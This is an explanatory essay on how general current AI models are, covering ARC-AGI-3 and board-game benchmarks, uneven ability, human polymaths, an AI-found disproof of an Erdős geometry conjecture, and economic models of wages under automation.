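Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, about five times as much as the newer model gained on the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long session. A game can produce more text than a network can process at once, so success depends on what the model retains from earlier moves. ARC Prize put the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000.

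The weights were the same in both runs, so the network could evidently work out nearly all of the games if it had a good enough record of what had happened. The lower score probably reflects lost or badly chosen notes more than an inability to infer rules. For a customer who can use OpenAI's software, 99.9% is the relevant figure. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives none of them special treatment. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement but published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work.

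TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, alongside users' complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra's faults. A model can get a perfect score on unfamiliar games and still draw such complaints, because a small game has clear feedback and a definite way to win, and many requests at work have neither.

The games may also have become more familiar to the models. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers, but developers could have trained their models on similar games in the months after the test's release. In a mathematics experiment, Chen and colleagues found that new questions of a familiar type were no harder for a model than the questions it had trained on. Some of the rise may therefore come from practice with this kind of game rather than better learning.

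### Learning a board game from notes

In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI took the opposite approach and tested models on an existing game that few people play, a card-driven board game about exploring a wilderness. A model tries to achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough of the part that Epoch uses takes experienced players two to four hours. The game involves very little spatial reasoning, so weak vision is not the main obstacle.

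Each model plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. Its weights do not change, so it can retain what it learns only in its own notes or in the summaries that replace older text when a session grows too long. Thirteen people completed the same exercise through a text-based website, and the best scored 21 out of 21.

In Epoch's early experiments, models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best human player. Astra's lead was even larger at first, because it had found a card that let it avoid much of the planning about travel and fatigue. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it. Finding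 the card was an achievement, but a test that one trick can decide is weak evidence of how a model would learn a game without such a trick.

A model can finish with a high score because it played well from the start, so Epoch AI measured the effect of practice by comparing each ten-game run with a separate run of only two games. In July 2026, the extra practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. These gains are better evidence of growing generality than the scores themselves, because they isolate improvement at a task the model was still learning.

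The gains depend partly on technical choices. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its session earlier, a difference of nearly three objectives, which is as many as most frontier models gain from practice. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, praised the game but concluded that the set-up probably held back models' ability to learn. Epoch accepted that the test probably does not measure the upper limit of that ability, but kept most of the set-up because it wants to know how models perform without special help.

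### Shrinking, or moving to harder tasks?

On a fixed set of short tasks, unevenness has to shrink as models improve, because no score can exceed 100%. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on its exam over six months. Part of that progress may come from how the prompts were selected. The testers chose prompts that particular models had failed in the spring, and a new model of the same overall quality would probably fail on different ones.

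Selection can also make models look more uneven than they are. Testers have little use for questions that every model gets right, so they keep looking for new failures. Google invited the public to submit, by 15 December, everyday questions that models still get wrong. ARC Prize moved from grids to games, and Epoch banned the card. Someone who looked only at the newest benchmarks would always see striking gaps, even if models' abilities were becoming steadily more uniform on everything else.

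Testers' choice of questions only partly explains the gaps in long projects, because small error rates also accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, unless it finds and corrects its mistakes. The research agents were bad at finding theirs, and Mollick's website and research paper also needed outside correction. As each step becomes more reliable, people give models longer projects, and the failures appear there instead.

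The answer therefore probably differs by kind of work. Models have become much more even on short questions in words, and they have started to improve at learning unfamiliar games. Vision has improved more slowly than language. Unevenness on projects that take a person weeks or months has become visible mainly because models can now attempt them. Testers could settle more of this by running every new generation of models on the same set of tasks, including those that have become easy, with the same harness.

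### People are uneven too

An excellent surgeon may know nothing about tax law, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. Judgements of jaggedness also favour people because they compare tasks that people find similarly hard. If they instead compared tasks that are similarly hard for networks, people would look very uneven. For example, repeating a list of 1,600 items may be nearly the same task for a network as repeating a list of 16, while people can repeat the short list with some effort but cannot repeat the long one.

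Unevenness between fields is a weak objection to calling a model general. A model that falls short in one field covers one field fewer, and the generalized mean described earlier can penalise that as heavily as the purpose requires. On the four-scale version of Epoch's index, the best models scored above experts in scientific knowledge but below them on abstract puzzles.

Unevenness within a field is more serious, because it weakens the evidence that a model covers the field. Examiners normally set a few dozen questions and assume that a candidate who answers them can answer the rest. For example, anyone who can solve a badly scrambled 15 puzzle can also solve one that is a single move from completion, so an examiner need not test both. That inference would have been wrong for Bhatia's network. The more uneven a model is, the more of the field examiners have to test before they can rely on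 it.

People with different skills also make up for one another's weaknesses, as when a surgeon asks an accountant about a tax problem. Copies of one model share the same weights and therefore most of the same weaknesses, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Models from different developers may complement each other better, to the extent that their errors differ.

Poor performance on unfamiliar tasks is the strongest evidence against generality, because a model that succeeds only on tasks its developers prepared it for has coverage but little ability beyond it. People also perform unevenly on unfamiliar tasks, and most of the 13 who finished Epoch's board game did not match the best player. But they learned the game from at most a few dozen hours of play, and they keep what they learned when the session ends. A model can use notes to carry some of what it learned into another session,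 but its weights do not change.

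## Human polymaths and the comparison with machines

A polymath is someone who has made substantial contributions to several distinct fields. In *The Last Renaissance Man*, the blogger JonLuca suggests that AI models could fill the same role, because they can apply expertise from every relevant field to a single goal. Whether the comparison holds depends on what human polymaths have done and why there have been so few.

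### From wide reading to original work

In *The polymath in the age of specialisation* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Peter Burke uses "polymath" only for scholars who have mastered several academic disciplines, not for all-rounders in art or sport. Some of his examples are "serial" polymaths, who move from one discipline to the next and take their old habits of thought with them. Vilfredo Pareto, for instance, began as a railway engineer and took the idea of equilibrium into economics and then sociology.

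Burke's *The Polymath* also includes weaker categories of polymath. *The Critic* describes the "clustered" polymath, who contributes to several closely connected fields, and the "passive" polymath, who studies many fields without contributing to them. The 18th-century Spanish monk Benito Jerónimo Feijóo was close to the passive kind. He kept up with new discoveries and wrote nine volumes on almost every subject, but Burke judged that he added nothing serious of his own.

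In *Creativity polymathy*, the psychologists Kaufman, Beghetto and colleagues grade creative contributions on four levels. "Mini-c" is an insight that is new only to the person who has it, and "little-c" is everyday inventiveness, such as improvising a good meal. "Pro-c" is original work at a professional standard, and "Big-C" is work that changes a field. They argue that polymathy is rare at the top level, mainly because training takes so long, but may be fairly common at lower levels. A dentist who writes songs for her friends and designs her own furniture would be a polymath at the little-c level.

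### What Thomas Young did and did not finish

The English physician Thomas Young (1773–1829) did original work in physiology, physics and the study of ancient Egypt. The neurologist Pearce lists his main results. Young presented a paper on the structure of the eye's lens to the Royal Society in 1793, when he was about 20. He later proposed that the retina has three kinds of receptor, each sensitive to a different primary colour. Engineers still use Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching.

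In 1801 Young showed that light can produce alternating bright and dark bands. Waves reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they do not, so the bands were evidence that light is a wave. Their spacing depends on the wavelength, and Young calculated approximate wavelengths for the seven colours that Newton had recognised. According to Burke, Young's study of tides gave him a model for thinking about light waves.

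Pearce goes too far in also crediting Young with deciphering the Rosetta Stone eight years before the French scholar Jean-François Champollion. Young correctly matched some Egyptian signs with sounds in royal names, but Champollion figured out how the whole script worked. Burke more accurately describes Young as making good progress when a more specialised scholar overtook him.

Young left other work unfinished too. Hermann von Helmholtz developed Young's theory of colour vision decades later, and it now carries both men's names. A colleague wrote to Young of the "universal regret" that his many interests kept him from completing his discoveries. Burke calls this habit of leaving projects for more enticing ones "Leonardo syndrome", after Leonardo da Vinci. Young's breadth also put his living at risk, so he published some of his work anonymously to keep the confidence of patients and fellow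 doctors.

### Talent in three fields

Suppose that a polymath must be in the top 1% in three particular fields, and that ability in one field is unrelated to ability in the others. The chance of qualifying is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. About 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify.

People's mental abilities, however, are positively correlated. If every pair of fields had a correlation of 0.5, roughly the average between mental tests, and abilities followed a normal distribution, the chance of leading in all three fields would rise to about one in 2,700, or about 3 million people. With a perfect correlation it would be one in 100, because the same people would lead in every field.

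The chance also rises if people can choose their fields. There are 1,140 ways to pick three fields from 20, so even if abilities were independent, about one person in 1,000 would be in the top 1% in at least three of the 20.

The top 1% is a low standard compared with Young's work, but these figures still suggest that the world has far more potential polymaths than actual ones. Most of them probably lack time rather than talent. If someone needs ten years to start doing original work in a field, a person who begins at 18 and studies three unrelated fields one after another will be 48 before they can do original work in all three.

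### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors have more to learn before they can contribute to it. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field and working in teams.

Jones found signs of both responses in US patents:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999.
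- The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- The probability that an inventor working alone would switch technical fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

The age figures are the least reliable because Jones obtained birth dates for only about a quarter of the 224,152 inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. The upward trend in team size is better supported, since it appears in all 36 technical categories.

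The invention of the microprocessor shows why narrow inventors need teams. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did.

One might expect inventors in fields with more to learn to start later, but they do not. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first patent was 29. Jones explains this with a model in which the cost of an inventor's education is

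*E* = (*bD*)^ε

where *D* is the amount of knowledge underlying a field, *b* is the share of it that the inventor learns, and ε is a positive constant. People choose between fields, so none can demand much more study than the others without paying better, and better pay attracts competitors until the advantage disappears. *E* therefore ends up about the same everywhere. If one field has twice as much underlying knowledge as another, its inventors learn half as large a share. They start at the same age but rely more on colleagues. Patents for drugs averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

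Team sizes could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because equipment became more expensive. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, separated these causes by studying how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked in isolation and were far ahead in some subfields but not in others. When their work became available around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong.

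In the Soviet-strong subfields, the average number of authors per paper outside the Soviet Union rose from 1.34 in the 20 years before 1990 to 1.78 in the 20 years after. In the other subfields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. The extra growth was about 8%, and authors in the Soviet-strong subfields also became more specialised. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition from immigrants is an unlikely explanation.

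This is good evidence that new knowledge pushes researchers towards teams and specialisation. But teams grew by 23% even in the subfields that received little Soviet work. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of that growth came from the ordinary accumulation of knowledge, rather than from cheaper communication or other causes.

*The Pace of Change and Creative Performance* used the same event to compare generalists with specialists. Generalist mathematicians did best in fields that were changing slowly, and specialists gained the advantage when change sped up. A person who follows several fields has less time to catch up in each.

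### Have polymaths disappeared?

Burke describes a long decline of polymaths with three crises, in the 17th century, the 19th century and the present. In each, knowledge grew faster than scholars could absorb it, and specialisation increased. Botany illustrates the first crisis. The ancient Greek physician Dioscorides described 500 species of plants, Caspar Bauhin described 6,000 in 1623, and John Ray described 18,000 in 1682.

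He also thinks polymaths have lost many of the positions that once supported them. Few scholars now have a private income, and librarians have little time to read. Michael Polanyi, professor of physical chemistry at the University of Manchester, once asked to keep his chair while he turned to philosophy, and the university agreed. An audience there laughed when Burke asked what would happen if Polanyi made the same request today.

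In *Polymaths are back from the dead*, Hoel (2025) quotes Burke as saying he could not identify any polymath born after 1960. Hoel can think of a few but broadly agrees. The observation is weaker than it sounds because people born after 1960 were still under 60 when Burke's book appeared in 2020, and a serial polymath may need several decades to establish a reputation in a second or third field.

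The historian Levitin, in *Masters of None?*, doubts that the earlier polymaths were as broad as they look. Optics, astronomy and geometry were all parts of "mathematics" in the 17th century, and scholars studied them together, so counting them as three fields makes an ordinary mathematician of the time look like a polymath. Levitin also thinks that Burke sets the standard too low by including people like the encyclopedist Pierre Bayle, whose letters show that he struggled with basic mathematics. Levitin suggests that modern polymaths may simply be less visible, because they work as librarians, teachers or editors.

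Neither side has a count that could settle the matter. According to S-USIH's *Book Review of The Polymath*, Burke studied 500 people over 500 years, but he chose them because they were polymaths, so they cannot show what share of scholars were polymaths in each century. Jones's patent data do measure a trend, but only for inventors over a few decades. The patent data and the Soviet evidence together make it likely that original work in several distant fields has become harder, but they do not show that nobody does it any more.

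### Learning, remembering and copying

Jones starts from the fact that everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. A model also starts with no knowledge, but pretraining takes months and covers every field at once. A person who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 50 years. A model trained on 10 trillion words would have processed nearly 4,000 times as many. The model gets around the limit of a human lifetime by processing more text, and it may need far more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

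Burke lists a formidable memory among the qualities a polymath needs, and a model can recall facts from more fields than any person. But Young could build on an idea about tides years later because he remembered it, whereas a model needs notes or further training to build on its own discoveries.

The clearest difference is that a model can be copied and a person can't. Jones notes that physical property can pass from one owner to another, but the knowledge in a person's head cannot, so every generation has to learn it again. A company can copy a model's weights like any other large file and run thousands of copies on different problems. Young had to choose between optics and hieroglyphs, but one copy of a model could continue with optics while another continued with hieroglyphs. However, the copies share the same weaknesses, so they are not equivalent to thousands of different polymaths.

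### A geometry problem solved with number theory

A model that scores highly in fifty fields resembles Feijóo more than Young, because Young's reputation rests on original results, which most benchmarks do not test for. The best evidence that a general model can contribute something original by combining fields comes from a geometry problem.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. In a grid with unit spacing, each point has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5. Four of the 12 lie along the grid lines, and the other eight lie in diagonal directions because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts these 12 points at distance 1 and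 raises the total to about 6*n*.

Erdős reached *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, by choosing distances that occur in more and more directions. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the model's proof and published a simpler version, which works roughly as follows:

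1. Treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1.
2. Replace them with a richer number system, in which each number has *f* coordinates and each coordinate is a point in a plane.
3. Find many numbers in this system that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to another number moves every coordinate by exactly one unit.
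4. Take all the numbers within a fixed range and keep only one coordinate of each. The result is a set of points in a plane with many unit distances.
5. Repeat with larger and larger values of *f*.

This gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, counting each pair twice. *A* and *B* don't change as *f* grows, so the exponent is about log *B* / log *A*, which is above 1 whenever *B* exceeds *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. The hard part is finding number systems that keep *B* above *A* however large *f* becomes. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build suitable ones from structures called infinite class field towers, but geometers had no obvious reason to look for them.

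The example in the simplified proof has an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, has since shown that the exponent can exceed 1 by 0.014.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks a mathematician would have needed an unlikely combination of qualities to find the proof. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about class field towers to see that the right ones exist.

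The obstacles included time and the risk of failure as well as knowledge. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the approach daunting because it takes a lot of time and often fails. A model can pursue many such ideas, even if they often fail.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found the counterexample if they had put in similar effort. But without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble that group to work on this problem. If she is right, the model, like a polymath, combined knowledge that is normally spread among people who do not work together.

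The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests judging the depth of the discovery by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. The first hint here might be "Look for a counterexample". With *k* yes-or-no hints there are 2*ᵏ* possible series, so each extra hint doubles the number that someone without help would have to search. Gowers guesses that this proof needs few hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture would need many more. He calls this speculation, and he would still have recommended the result to a leading mathematical journal without hesitation.

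OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its search. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another general model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the same central approach without internet access. It worked within a system of many agents that carried partial results and failed attempts through 15 rounds of exploration. But the system's developers ran the test after OpenAI's announcement, when they already knew that a model could solve the problem. Their description of the resulting 22-page draft does not mention independent verification.

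The success is also weak evidence about how often models fail at such work. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this solution. Wood points out that AI systems have often produced supposed proofs that turned out to be wrong, and warns that mathematicians are not ready for arguments that are convincing but false.

Geometry and number theory are both parts of mathematics, so by Burke's categories this is the work of a clustered polymath. To match Young, one model would need accepted contributions in subjects as far apart as light, the eye and an ancient script. Anthropic's reports of new results in black hole physics, electronics and gene therapy come closer, but they still need confirmation from outside the company.

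### Choosing problems and answering for results

OpenAI gave its model a list of problems, whereas Young chose his own. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best mathematics AI has done independently has come from running models through whole lists of open problems. Mathematicians instead pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply.

The choice of question can matter as much as the ability to answer it. Levitin gives the example of Newton, who described gravity mathematically without explaining its cause. Leibniz dismissed this as unscientific and spent years on a theory that would connect everything. Only Newton's narrower question led to further discoveries.

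A model does make some choices once it has a problem. According to Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the paper, the OpenAI model used most of its written reasoning to look for a counterexample, although the prevailing opinion was that none existed. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking interesting questions too, so this difference from human polymaths may not last.

Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine. Young could lose patients over a bad theory, and his colleagues could ask him to defend it. A model has no career or reputation to lose, so its developer or the people who publish its results have to answer for those results. In the geometry case, outside mathematicians checked the proof and put their names to a version of it.

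Wood found that the model's paper had left out closely related earlier work. When a mathematician does not cite such work, readers assume the mathematician did not know about it, because professional rules require researchers to credit ideas that influenced them. Readers cannot assume the same of a model that may have learned from those papers in training. Wood wants mathematicians to agree on how to credit ideas that reach them through AI. Victor Wang raises a related question about the earlier researchers, who may not have expected a company to benefit from their work in this way.

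### Looking for contradictions between fields

A more ambitious proposal would have models search for contradictions between distant fields. Someone who knows *N* fields can compare *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of them, which is three pairs for a person who knows three fields but 1,225 for a model that knows 50. For each pair, the model would check whether the two fields contain conflicting claims, work out a more consistent view and use it in the next round of comparisons. For example, it might compare what economists and psychologists believe about how payment affects motivation.

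Models may not reason well enough to do this reliably. Experts also often use a more careful version of a theory than the one they present to outsiders, so an apparent contradiction between two fields may exist only between one field's research and the other's textbooks. Even when a contradiction is real, specialists tend to resist corrections from other fields.

Checking the results would be much harder than for the geometry proof. Wang notes that verification went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. A dispute between economics and psychology usually has no proof to check. Suppose a model examines 1,000 apparent contradictions, of which 50 are real. If it identifies 90% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, it will report 45 real contradictions and 95 false ones. Someone would have to examine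 all 140, and few people know both fields well enough.

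## What breadth implies for human work

Around 1900, roughly two in five American workers farmed. Fewer than one in fifty do now, but this did not cause permanent mass unemployment, because there was plenty of other work that tractors and harvesters could not do. A tractor cannot keep accounts or nurse a patient. A general-purpose network can help with accounts, and a later one might control a robot that nurses. Some people therefore expect the usual escape from automation to close, and their argument has four steps:

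1. Earlier machines took over some tasks, and workers moved to tasks that the machines could not do.
2. A sufficiently general system can also do the tasks that workers would move to, including ones that do not exist yet.
3. Employers will use the system for every task it can do.
4. Displaced workers will therefore find no other work that pays enough to live on.

The historical pattern holds over the long term but is less reassuring for individuals. Much of the move away from farming happened over generations, as farmers' children took other jobs. Someone who loses a trade at 50 may never earn as much again.

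The claim about general systems is only partly true so far. Models can do most kinds of computer work to some degree, but their abilities are uneven, and they do little physical work. If training in one field helps as little in distant fields as the training experiments suggest, developers have to prepare a model for each new occupation, and people could earn a living in that occupation until the model is ready.

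The step about employers overlooks a limit on any machine, however capable: while it does one task, it cannot do another.

### Why a better machine can still leave work for people

Suppose a person can write 2 reports or make 4 care visits in an hour, and a machine can write 100 reports or make 20 visits. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 5 reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in visits, meaning that they give up less other work to make one.

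If the machine spends one hour on reports instead of visits, people must make the 20 visits it would have made. That takes them five hours, in which they could have written 10 reports. The machine writes 100 reports in its hour, so the total rises by 90 and the number of visits stays the same. While machine time is scarce, it therefore makes sense for people to do the visits, even though the machine does them five times faster.

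This reasoning, which economists usually trace to David Ricardo's 1817 account of trade between countries, shows that people would still have useful work, but not what it would pay. Suppose machines become so plentiful that a company will send one on a visit for $1. Customers who don't mind whether they get a machine or a person won't pay a person more than $1 either, so someone who makes four visits an hour earns at most $4. A machine that earns $20 an hour from visits can write reports for 20 cents each, so a person who writes two an hour would earn only 40 cents. Visits would still be the person's best choice, but $4 an hour may not cover rent.

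Whether $4 an hour is a living wage depends on what it buys. It would buy 20 reports, ten times as many as the person could write in that hour. If machines made food, clothing and medicine equally cheap, $4 might buy plenty of them. Housing would be harder to make cheap, because machines can't make more land in a city. Some customers would also pay extra for a human visitor. But if the law set a minimum wage above $4, employers would have a reason to send the machine instead.

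All this depends on how scarce machine time is. If there were so few machines that all of them wrote reports, the price of a visit could be as high as 5 reports, because diverting a machine to make the visit would mean giving up 5 reports. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips and electricity, so the supply of computing limits how many copies can run.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

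Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine that does some of them can make the person who does the others more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

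In a simplified example, a product needs three tasks and is worth $100 if all three are perfect. The quality of each task rises steadily from 0 to a perfect 1 over four hours of work. A worker with six hours spends two on each task, so each has a quality of 0.5 and the product is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $12.50.

Now a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.6. The worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 0.75 and the product's value to about $34. Most of the gain comes from the worker's extra time. Even a machine that did the task worse than the worker, at a quality of 0.3, would raise the value to about $17.

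Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines do only part of a job. Indices of "exposure" to AI add up the tasks in each occupation that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb warn that when tasks depend on one another, these indices overstate how many people will be displaced. A firm may also find it worthwhile to automate several tasks together but not any one of them alone, so gradual improvements in machines can cause sudden changes at work.

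The protection weakens once machines can do every task. If they do all three with a quality of 0.6, the firm can make a $21.60 product without a worker. A worker who does one task perfectly raises the value to $36, so the worker is worth at most $14.40 to the firm. That maximum falls to $8.10 at a machine quality of 0.9, and to zero with perfect machines.

Charles Jones, a different economist from the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back a whole economy. Suppose tasks cannot replace one another at all and machines do a share *s* of the work instantly. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of

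1 / (1 − *s*)

If displaced workers could do the remaining tasks, automating 80% of the work would multiply output by 5, and automating 99% would multiply it by 100, making the people who do the last 1% extremely productive. But if the last tasks were all surgery, a former translator would gain little from surgeons' high pay.

Research may already have a bottleneck of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of AI agents a short statement of a topic or field and telling them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimated a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The paper also cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those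 who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

But checking is also a task, and software already does part of it, as in the computer verification of the Riemann proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask why an institution would keep paying researchers when it could buy computing time instead.

Some AI agents have tried to hire people for the parts of a task they cannot do. In *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) reports that clients' agents have posted job advertisements on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. According to its chief executive, Hayden Brown, the agents have had little success so far.

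### Pay when computers can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen if no bottleneck needed people. In this model, AGI means computers could do all valuable work, although some of it might take too much computing to be worthwhile. Restrepo, a Yale economist, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

The model divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Restrepo's tentative examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

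Restrepo argues that comparative advantage could not permanently reserve any bottleneck work for people, because the supply of computing keeps growing while the supply of human labour does not. Machines would produce more of everything else until the shortage of human labour held the economy back. It would then be profitable to use computers for the bottleneck work too. In the earlier example, machines would start making care visits. People could still make visits too, but the cost of a machine visit would limit their pay.

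Restrepo's formula for pay generalises the $4 limit. Suppose an hour of someone's work would take computers α units of computing, and each unit could produce output worth *A* elsewhere. Employing the person frees those α units, so

hourly wage = *A* × α

If an hour of a person's work would take 20 units of computing, and each unit could produce $1.50 of output, the person earns $30 an hour. People earn the most by doing the work that would take computers the most computing, so the formula uses the α for that work. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the formula gives, because automating their work would be profitable at a higher wage.

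Wages in this model stop growing with the economy. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing available and *H* is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work. Workers receive a share *H*/(*Q* + *H*) of all income. Suppose *H* is 100 units. With 100 units of computing, workers receive half of all income, with 900 they receive 10%, and with 9,900 they receive 1%. Each worker's pay is the same in all three cases, and the owners of the computers receive all the growth.

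That point could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains would have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers, and computing would have to double about 16 times to match them. This is only a rough guide, because a job may take an AI system far more or far less computing than it takes a brain.

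Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some could set up a zone without AGI, work as people do now and produce more than they could earn outside it. Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy, though AGI might help to expand the supply of both. Even if total wages rose, workers with particular skills could earn less.

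Workers' pay might fall suddenly. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when they can afford the computing, so pay changes gradually. If computing is plentiful and only the method is missing, firms adopt each new method as soon as it exists. Pay for a skill then drops once machines can do the last task that only people with that skill could do.

Another model gives a gloomier result because it includes a further scarce input. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes output as

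*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *A* stands for the level of technology, *K* for traditional capital such as factories, *L* for human labour and *M* for machines that can replace it perfectly. As *M* grows, each worker has less traditional capital, so wages fall. In a common version of this formula, wages are proportional to *A* times the cube root of *K*/(*L* + *M*). If *L* + *M* grew eightfold while *A* and *K* stayed the same, wages would halve. If *K* also grew eightfold, wages would not change, and better technology would raise them. The forecast of falling wages therefore depends on *M* growing fast enough to outweigh growth in *A* and *K*.

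In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they need and suppose that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. For a given supply of labour and capital, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then fall, so rising wages today would not show that wages will keep rising.

Physical work might delay the fall in workers' share of income. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, can take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's formulas and finds that people could keep essential physical tasks for a long time. But unless computing stopped growing or machines could never do these tasks, people would eventually lose them and workers' share of income would still shrink.

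### Two tests of paid work

These models describe what would happen if machines could do nearly all work. To find out how close current models are, researchers have compared them with professionals on tasks that people do for money. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index a month later:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
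|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Source | Experts wrote the tasks | Freelancers had completed the projects on Upwork |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Videos, 3D models, designs and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | About 47% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

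To build GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations that people do mainly on computers from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager prepares a quotation for medical equipment that meets international standards. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. The score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties.

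GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

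That model is now several generations old, and OpenAI gave no score for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, but it compares models only with one another, so it does not show how newer models compare with people.

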